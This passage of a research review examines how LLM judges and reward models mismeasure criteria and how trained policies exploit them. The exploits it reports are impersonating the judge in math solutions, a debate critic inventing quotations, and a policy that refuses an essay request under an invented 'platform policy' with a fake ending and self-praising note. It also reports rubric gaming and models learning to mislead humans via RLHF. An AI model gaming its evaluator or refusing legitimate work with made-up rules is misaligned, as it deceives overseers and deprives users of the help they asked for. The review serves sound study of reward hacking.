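| Nothing (every reply gets a 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

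The last judge passes the first half of the test perfectly, although it never reads the reply. The sizes of the score changes matter as well as their directions. The third judge correctly lowers its score after the second edit, but it takes off only 1.2 points for the missing date and contact, while it adds 2.8 for warmth. It would therefore give a reply with both edits 7.5, more than the original, which is the mistake the shop's judge made at the start.

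Whether an edit should change the score depends on the criterion. If the shop had asked for the friendlier reply, adding thanks should raise the score and removing the date should not change it.

### Judges that mix up criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran an early large-scale test of this kind. They read about 300 papers, settled on definitions for 11 common criteria, and designed 18 kinds of edit. Each edit was meant to make a text worse on one criterion and on any broader criterion that includes it. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower the scores for grammaticality and fluency but not for informativeness. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables. Forty annotators checked a sample, and their judgments matched the intended effects in 94.4 percent of cases when they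 used the most detailed definitions.

The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores after four of the edits. Bold marks the criterion that each edit was meant to damage.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | **3.68** |
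| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.05 |

When a summary named the wrong brand as the best one, GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar score almost as much as its score for consistency with the source, although the grammar was fine. When a summary's sentences were shuffled, GPT-3.5 barely lowered the coherence score, which should have dropped.

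More explicit instructions helped little. When Hu and colleagues told the judge to rely only on the given criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. They also had it list relevant problems before scoring, check its own evaluation, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none of these was generally effective. When they left out the criterion, the judge's scores still changed in much the same way in response to grammar and contradictions. This suggests that the judge applied a default standard of quality, which the stated criterion changed only a little.

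GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the data, responded better than GPT-3.5 to damage that was relevant to the criterion, but was worse at ignoring damage that was irrelevant. A more capable judge is therefore not necessarily better at both tasks. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging, did worst on both.

These judges are now old, but small models still have trouble keeping to a criterion. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of rubric items in 2026, their judge mostly kept its verdicts. Evidence on newer commercial models comes from a test of a single criterion, described below.

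### Rewriting twice

An edit isolates the effect of warmth only if it changes nothing else. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and such models tend to change more than they were told to. A model told to make a reply warmer may also correct a typo or tidy the layout, and if the score then rises, either of those changes could be the reason.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for reward models called *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). The rewriter reverses its own change, and the method then compares the scores of the two rewrites, ignoring the original's score. Suppose a cool reply with a typo scores *c*, warmth adds *w*, and correcting the typo adds *t*.

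| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Cool original, with typo | c |
| First rewrite: warm, typo corrected | c + w + t |
| Second rewrite: cool again, typo still corrected | c + t |

The first rewrite beats the original by *w* + *t*, which overstates the effect of warmth. It beats the second rewrite by *w* alone. In general, if Re(y, a) is reply *y* rewritten to have attribute value *a*, and R is the reward model's score, the estimate for a cool original is

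R(Re(y, warm)) − R(Re(Re(y, warm), cool))

If the original reply is warm, the rewriter makes it cool and then makes the cool version warm again. The cool rewrite's score is subtracted from the warm rewrite's score. The average difference over many replies estimates the effect of warmth on the score.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute whose true effect they knew. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should make no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, though it wasn't asked to, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while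 comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole data set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the attribute's value. Rewriting for warmth could easily violate the first condition. Making a reply warmer usually adds sentences and making it cooler usually removes them, so the two rewrites would also differ in length. A warm rewrite might also add a useful offer to check the other table legs, and the cool one might remove it. The estimated effect of warmth would then include the value of that help. Someone still has to read the rewrites, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging their quality is subjective.

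Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark. The usual way to measure length bias is to subtract the average score of short replies from that of long ones. In ordinary data, long replies may also be more complete or better organized, so the difference also includes the effects of those qualities. The double-rewrite estimates for length were much smaller, and the researchers concluded that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of the simpler method. Developers had designed one of the reward models to correct several biases of another, including length. It improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may also have started to penalize complexity.

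For sentiment, the simple comparison instead gave estimates that were too small. Warmth is closely related to positive sentiment, so an audit that only compares averages could underestimate how much a judge relies on warmth.

Even if length has only a small direct effect on the reward model's score, a trained policy may still write long replies. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies with examples and caveats, the policy may add more of them, which makes its replies longer. RATE measures how a reward model responds to an attribute, not how a policy trained with it will behave.

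### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both halves of the test on the same judges. They write J(x) for a judge's verdict on text *x*, and Tx for the text after an edit *T*. Then

S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)) for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)) for edits that change the correct verdict

*S* is the judge's *invariance* and *R* its *sensitivity*. A valid judge needs both to be high. This is a test of construct validity, the term in psychological testing for the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure.

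Averaging *S* and *R* into a single number would hide how a judge fails. A judge that always gives the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1, yet both average 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so even strong evidence that a judge ignores irrelevant edits doesn't show that it responds to relevant ones.

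Their argument works best against averages. Taking the smaller of the two numbers would correctly reject both extreme judges. But it would give 0.3 both to a judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.3 and to one with S = 0.3 and R = 0.95. A developer would want to know which they had, because the first barely rewards a policy for improving the target, while the second rewards it for cosmetic changes.

Changing a judge's settings can also improve one number while worsening the other. If a judge gives grades and a cut-off turns them into verdicts, moving the cut-off changes how often edits flip the verdict. Comparing two judges' sensitivity at their existing cut-offs can therefore make the worse judge look better. Chen and colleagues asked every judge for grades, tried a range of cut-offs, and compared the judges only where *S* was at least 0.90.

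### A test on scientific claims

The criterion in this experiment was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened the *scope* of a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others raised its *strength* by removing "may", deleting the conditions under which researchers observed the result, or adding a word such as "substantially". Edits irrelevant to the criterion changed the formatting, made the wording more formal, or reordered the clauses.

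Human annotators decided whether each edit really changed the claim. An earlier version of the experiment had left this to a language model, which rejected all 12 verified strength edits as changes in wording that didn't matter. Filtering this way would have kept only the changes that models already detect. In the final version, three annotators independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Any two of them agreed 85 percent of the time on average, and 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits remained in the test.

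Averaged over seven judges, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319. The judges changed their verdicts after 5.5 percent of the irrelevant edits and 31.9 percent of the relevant ones, so they responded more often to the target than to surface changes but missed about two thirds of the changes that should have mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, with an invariance of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, at 0.093, but its invariance was 0.979, so an audit that measured only invariance would have ranked it above Claude Haiku 4.5.

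These judges were much steadier than GPT-3.5 was in the test by Hu and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because reordering a clause is a milder change than filling a text with spelling mistakes.

The judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength, with sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. This was true of all seven judges, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. Resampling the original sentences gave an interval of 0.052 to 0.189 for the average difference.

 

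The two groups of edits overlap more than their averages suggest. Judges noticed a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", in 44.5 percent of cases and a removed hedge in only 21.0 percent. But they noticed deleted conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Chen and colleagues report that their division into scope and strength explains 40 percent of the variation between kinds of edit, and that a different division they devised afterwards explains 50 percent. They also write in the abstract that the two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways to a demand for accuracy, but in the body of the paper they list that experiment as not measured.

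One plausible reason for the low figure on hedges is that deleting a "may" leaves a fluent, confident sentence with nothing visibly wrong. A missing delivery date is also an absence the judge has to notice, but it is a much larger change, so the furniture shop can't use the result for hedges to estimate how often its judge would overlook a missing date.

The study covers one narrow criterion, and most of its judges were small, inexpensive models. Its results also do not show whether scores are invariant to length. Chen and colleagues excluded two kinds of irrelevant edit meant to lengthen sentences because the annotators did not agree well enough on whether these edits left the claim unchanged. The annotators disagreed partly because early versions inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. After a filter removed those phrases, one annotator still held that describing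 something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

Counting changed verdicts is also a coarse way to measure a judge that supplies rewards, because reinforcement learning uses differences in score. Even if the grade doesn't cross the cut-off, a half-point drop for overclaiming still discourages it, and a half-point rise after a change of format still rewards the format. Measuring raw scores instead could show that the same judges are both more sensitive and less invariant.

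### Benchmarks that surface features can predict

If judges miss so much, their high agreement with benchmark labels needs explaining. Chen and colleagues looked for the explanation in the labels, using a version of the partial-input test from research on natural language inference. They trained simple predictors to choose the preferred reply in each pair from one of three inputs: reply length, short sequences of characters, or counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words. Random guessing would be right half the time.

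| Benchmark | Origin of the labels | Correct choices from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Construction of the pairs | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

A fifth benchmark, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single replies, so it has no figure for pairs. Calling the features "surface" is not quite accurate, since sequences of up to five characters can identify many words.

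Trying to remove one clue to the preferred reply can introduce the opposite clue. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers tried to keep preferred replies from being longer than rejected ones. In the published data, the preferred reply is longer in only 40.3 percent of pairs, so always choosing the shorter reply is right 59.7 percent of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair at three levels of style, which makes style a poor predictor of which reply is better. This works only if all the style combinations are used. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, the better reply was always the plainer one.

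Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that they matched MT-Bench's human votes in 79 to 85 percent of the pairs where people had a preference. Guessing would match 50 percent, and the surface predictor matched 67 percent on MT-Bench, so roughly half of the judges' advantage over guessing could be gained without assessing what the replies said. This is only an estimate because the two studies used somewhat different sets of pairs.

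As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that any judge uses it. It doesn't prove that the votes were wrong either, because people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. The clues were also largely specific to each benchmark. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on a different benchmark, it did only slightly better than chance. Still, agreement with these labels is weak evidence that a judge assesses the target, and a developer can measure how weak by running a surface predictor on the same pairs.

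### The same text with a different label

Some experiments avoid the problems of rewriting by leaving the text alone and changing only a label attached to it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, 100 of each. After each pair, they added labels stating where each text was from, such as that one was written in 1950 and the other in 2025. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label. They also counted how many of the judges' written explanations mentioned the label.

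| Labels on the two stories | Shift towards the first label, lowest to highest judge | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 9 to 71 points | 0 to 5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 to 74 points | 1.5 to 13% |
| Human author or language model | 7 to 45 points | 0 to 1.5% |

The judges didn't react to every label. The shifts for the author's gender ranged from about −6 to +4 points with no consistent direction, and those for ethnicity were similarly small. With only 100 pairs per condition, shifts of a few points could easily be chance. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), had reported the pattern for dates and authorship with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges.

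The explanations were a poor guide to what influenced a verdict. Claude 3 Haiku had the 71-point shift for dates, but its explanations never mentioned them. On the factual questions, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46 percent of Qwen3-235B's explanations, although swapping that label hardly changed its choices. A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check for reliance on warmth could therefore miss a strong effect or worry about one that doesn't exist.

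Some of these labels are informative. A factual answer from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, and the prompt did not tell the judges to ignore the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues treat any reliance on the labels as a fault, which is easier to defend for stories than for factual answers. The judges also shifted more on stories, by an average of 23 points compared with 18, and mentioned the labels less.

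Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used a criterion for which authorship should matter even less. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write versions in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage better matched the named style, with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

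| | People chose the AI passage | Models chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. The original labels named Queneau, so readers might have been responding to his fame rather than to human authorship in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a bias of similar size. They found it again when the labels credited an award-winning AI and an unnamed human. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that people's preference for AI rephrasings of a text rose from 51.2 to 68.4 percent when the label described them as human-written.

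The models' larger shift suggests that replacing human judges with language models can strengthen a bias that people already have. A policy in training normally has no control over the labels around its replies, but it can write that its advice is up to date or comes from long experience. These experiments don't show whether a judge would reward such a claim inside a reply the way it rewards a label outside it.

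### An audit that found almost no verbosity bias

The audit by Norman and colleagues seems to contradict much of this. It covered 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every one. Norman and colleagues contrast this with studies from around 2023 that found large effects of length and style, and recommend that standard checks of judges no longer put verbosity first.

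They correlated the difference in length between two replies with the judge's verdict, using unedited MT-Bench pairs. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so none of the 21 values is distinguishable from zero. But a correlation of zero could mean either that the judge ignores length, or that it favours length but the longer replies in this set are otherwise slightly worse, so the two effects cancel. Lengthening the same reply without adding content would distinguish between these explanations, if annotators could agree that the content had stayed the same.

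Chen and colleagues argue that the finding is compatible with their own because the surface clues are in the benchmark's labels, not in the judges. That is probably only part of the explanation. Judges that match the human votes in about 80 percent of pairs should pick up some of whatever predicts those votes. If length were the main clue, their verdicts would probably correlate with length too. The predictor may have relied more on formatting or wording, or on a relationship with length that a simple correlation misses.

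The audit and RATE both suggest that length has a smaller direct effect than early reports implied. Developers have long known about length bias, and the MT-Bench prompt already warned judges against it. A judge that has learned to ignore length may still respond to a date label or overlook a missing hedge, so the low figure for verbosity is not evidence about other correlates. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing it, because they used one prompt for comparing replies and turned off or limited written reasoning in models that normally produce it.

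The same audit includes a cleaner test of invariance, since reversing the order of two replies changes neither reply. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs repeatedly, with a reliability of 0.992. Yet it chose the reply in one position about 69 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 departed from an even split by less than half a percentage point.

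None of these experiments made a reply warmer and then checked whether a judge rated it more professional. RATE's estimates for sentiment come closest, but they concern reward models that score replies in general, with no written criterion. The furniture shop would have to run that test on its own replies and have a manager confirm that each edit changed the warmth but not the competence.

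## Training experiments: what policies learn from these judges

Edited replies test only the judge. It takes a training run to find out whether a policy trained against that judge becomes warmer and whether its replies get worse.

### Proxy and gold curves

Most of these studies follow Gao and colleagues' 2022 design. The researchers train a policy against a *proxy score* from a reward model or judge. They periodically save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and measure its outputs with a *gold score* that they trust more. If both scores rise, training seems to be working. If the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, the policy is learning something that only the proxy rewards. The curves don't show what that is, so researchers also have to read the outputs or measure particular features of them.

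The proxy and gold curves do not always diverge. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), best-of-*n* sampling did not lower the gold score even with 256 replies per prompt, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to look for a decline. In the furniture example, with 256 replies per prompt, hardly any of the selected replies were professional. The difference depends on how often a policy produces outputs that the proxy badly overrates, and a real policy may do so less often than the invented one.

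When a program can check the answers, the gold score is simply correct. For a quality like "professional", researchers often use a stronger language model, which makes errors of its own. Write its score as T + e, where T is the true quality of a reply and e is the gold judge's error. By the covariance formula, training on a proxy score s changes the average gold score at the rate

Cov(T, s) + Cov(e, s)

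Cov(T, s) is the real change in quality. Cov(e, s) is positive whenever the gold judge overrates the replies that the training judge scores highly. If both judges score warmer replies higher, the gold score rises as the policy becomes warmer, even if professionalism stays the same.

A stronger judge is therefore more useful for detecting failure than for confirming success. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, at least one judge is wrong about the new outputs, more likely the weaker one. If both scores rise, the judges may share an error. Using several gold judges helps only with errors they don't share. The two gold reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, had a correlation of 0.925. Comparing them showed that the Qwen-based model favoured Qwen's outputs by about 0.05 standard deviations, but could not have shown a preference they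 shared.

### Mathematics with known answers

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) avoided this difficulty by training on competition mathematics, where they could compare each final answer with a known one. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

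The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable, because the policy was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In the transcripts, the policy began to use authoritative language, rely on shortcuts, and declare problems flawed. It also inserted commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. This commentary appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

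An authoritative tone is a correlate, like warmth, because people who have solved a problem tend to write about it confidently. Writing text that impersonates the judge is closer to tampering. The experiment shows that the policy's writing changed and became less correct, but not how much of the decline came from tone and how much from impersonation. Separating the two effects would have required edits that removed one feature and kept the other.

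The researchers then added a critic. In this *debate* setup, the same policy writes a solution and, as the critic, argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. If a fraction r of the votes accept the solution, the solver receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for many more steps than before. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the ordinary judge and the known answers, or about 45 percent.

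Two points is a modest gain. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying up. That is the right emphasis for a task like the furniture shop's, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. But debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so some of its stability could come from learning more slowly.

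The critic exploited the judge too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, describes how the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It also made genuine criticisms, such as pointing out skipped steps. Although its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so late in training. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

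In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The main results depend on a word limit, which worked up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's preference for length, whereas the audit by Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges. The two findings are compatible because the audit used ordinary replies to ordinary questions. A judge may show no length bias among such replies and still favor a long, insistent text written to win its vote.

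The researchers tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver. This is reasonable as long as the solver improves, but a 150-word limit can also cut off an objection that takes longer to explain. They also tried removing the critic and having the judge compare two solutions instead of scoring one. The policy exploited this judge sooner, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Pairwise comparison, the usual way to collect verdicts on style, therefore does not by itself prevent this exploitation.

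### Outputs that fool the gold judge

For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had already run an experiment of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and its result is a reason for caution.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored replies to general user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges scored replies immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three small policies against these judges and had the gold judge score the policies' replies to 1,000 new requests.

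| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar failure |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Similar failure |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

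Agreement, scored on a scale where 100 is perfect, did not predict how training would go. The rubrics produced the judge with the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still failed. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and raised the peak, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the failure.

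Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that copying the gold judge's reasoning had not solved the problem, although it appeared to from the curves alone. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, citing "platform policy", and inserted a line marking the end of its response. Below that line it added a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that forbade writing essays. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The gold judge gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to describe the trick.

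The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, the same policy beat the baseline model's answers about 90 percent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from the other two starting models did much worse there. A policy trained against a judge that compared replies in pairs used a related strategy and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult prompts.

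A judge that learns its reasoning from the gold judge probably learns some of its errors as well, which makes Cov(e, s) large. GPT-4.1 may share those errors too. It also comes from OpenAI, so its verdicts don't show whether the trick would work on other developers' models that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b. Much of the strategy is tampering, since the false ending and the note of praise are made to look like something other than the reply. But the strategy also exploits a real association, because refusing a forbidden request is good behaviour and the invented policy made the request look forbidden. The outputs, rather than either score, make it certain that the target was lost in this experiment, because the user asked for an essay and got none.

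### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics leave less room for such tricks in medicine and science, since the judge has to decide on specific items. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics written for each question. The reward was the weight of the items that the judge counted as met, divided by the total weight. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no role in training.

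With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The panel's three members also unanimously rejected a growing share of the credits the judge had newly given since the previous checkpoint. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

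The rising share of errors among new credits is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because the share would rise as real improvement runs out even if the number of errors stayed the same. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives some support for a real decline. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

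The wrongly credited items fell into three groups of roughly equal size:

- The judge accepted part of what an item required. In the furniture case, it might credit "gives a delivery date and names a contact" to a reply with only the date.
- The judge treated something unstated as if the reply had stated it.
- The judge accepted a loose match, for example crediting "confirms that the warranty covers the damage" to a reply that merely mentions warranties.

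The loose matches fit Kahneman's description of attribute substitution well, because it is easier to see whether a reply mentions a topic than whether it makes the right claim about it. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. These runs support the whole sequence, in which a judge relies on an easier attribute and a policy exploits it without a matching gain in quality. A model panel measured quality, and each setting was run once.

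Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those replies were under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. The measure tracked the panel's score in every run, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and gave a stopping time within 100 steps of the panel's. But it compares the policy with the rubric, so it doesn't protect against a rubric with the wrong requirements.

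In the medical run with the stronger judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

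The rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including required content. Items that required a fact, a disclaimer or a format carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and items that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of penalty items it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its replies also became much longer and contained more false claims.

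The training changed the replies, and overall quality apparently fell. A judge can produce this result even if it applies every item correctly and never mistakes one attribute for another, so better judging would not have been enough to prevent it. In both subjects, though, quality fell much less with the stronger judge than with the weak one.

The unfavorable assessment of the trained model depends on judges working without a rubric, who are also prone to halo effects, where an impression of one quality affects ratings of others. Conciseness suffered most, so a general dislike of bloated replies may have lowered the accuracy ratings. The increase in false claims is more direct evidence, though longer replies have more room for them. HealthBench can't resolve this uncertainty because about three quarters of its weight also rewards the presence of content. Physicians comparing the two models'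 replies without a rubric would provide a better test.

### Learning the judge's vocabulary

*Prompt optimization* can exploit a judge without changing a model's parameters. A language model rewrites an agent's instructions, runs the agent again and keeps the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts.

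In one case, an agent had to flag clauses that broke company policy and explain why. A judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer. Because the judge gave great weight to certain standard terms, the optimizer produced instructions for the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

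This appears to be a small example of optimizing a criterion through a correlated attribute, because the judge relied on vocabulary and the agent supplied it without improving the work. But precision in finding defects does not measure the quality of an explanation. Wahi also describes this kind of judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the 80 percent may be sound explanations that the judge had wrongly rejected before. The result also comes from a single run on a test suite with fewer than 20 cases.

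Wahi then tried to repair a different judge, which rated code quality from 1 to 5 and was too lenient. It praised one service's code as idiomatic and gave it 4 for robustness, although the service never released the memory it used. A human expert gave it 1. This judge also relied on a correlated attribute, since tidy code is usually better code.

The repair took six rounds. At baseline, in the first round, the judge's score exactly matched the reference for 25 of 54 code repositories. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the score for known defects and added steps for checking the code, but the number of matches stayed between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same but the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score, and the number of matches rose to 28.

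Wahi concludes that constraining the order of a judge's output works better than giving it advice. The failure of the advice fits what Hu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, but the evidence for the constraint is a gain of only three repositories out of 54 over the baseline. Human engineers had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to imitate them labelled the rest. The judge matched 80 percent of the labels on the 15 repositories used for tuning but 52 percent overall, so even an apparently successful repair may not carry over to new cases. Reasoning first also does not protect a judge under training pressure, as the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment show.

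### Updating the judge during training

All these judges stayed fixed while the policy changed. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried correcting the judge during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research, using each policy's own base model as its judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for a human expert and provided the gold score.

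When policies were trained against an uncorrected judge, the expert's score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. For stories, stopping at the peak captured only 8 percent of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores. For research plans, it captured 39 percent. Finding the peak required expert scores every 50 to 100 steps.

To update the judge, they stopped training, collected the expert's written assessments of the latest outputs, and used these either to rewrite the judge's prompt or to fine-tune it. Writing rubrics into the prompt raised the recovered share to about 35 percent for stories but did not beat the uncorrected judge for research plans. Almost all the benefit came from the first update. Fine-tuning recovered around 80 percent for stories, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of the improvement for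 research plans, with 10 times fewer.

The judge was harder to exploit when its training data included the expert's written comments. When the researchers fine-tuned a judge on the expert's numerical scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. The judge trained on full assessments lasted much longer, and one trained on the comments without the scores did about as well with the same amount of data. A plausible explanation is that a comment, unlike a score, can identify why a story is bad, such as a sentimental ending, which helps to separate the target from its correlates. The study did not test this explanation by measuring particular traits.

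The results only partly match the theory. Using a simplified model of training, Ye and Benton derive essentially the covariance formula, in which the expert's score should rise as long as it positively correlates with the judge's. The correlation did shrink during training, as predicted, but in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. One possible reason is that the formula leaves out the parameters that all replies share. For a developer monitoring this correlation, a positive value is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that training is still helping.

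If the expert's score is a fair measure of the target, these experiments show the target declining under an uncorrected judge, but they do not show which attribute the judge relied on. The expert is also another language model, and training on its scores for long enough made the outputs much the same. The researchers stopped those runs by hand, so "100 percent" means the best result before the expert's scores stopped being reliable.

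### The dispute over models that mislead people

Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human preferences made models better at convincing human judges but no more correct. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs.

In their ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found that the code for the story task gave the reward model the question, the answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The reward model could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy did get the stories, but the code cut them so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained the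 information needed to answer.

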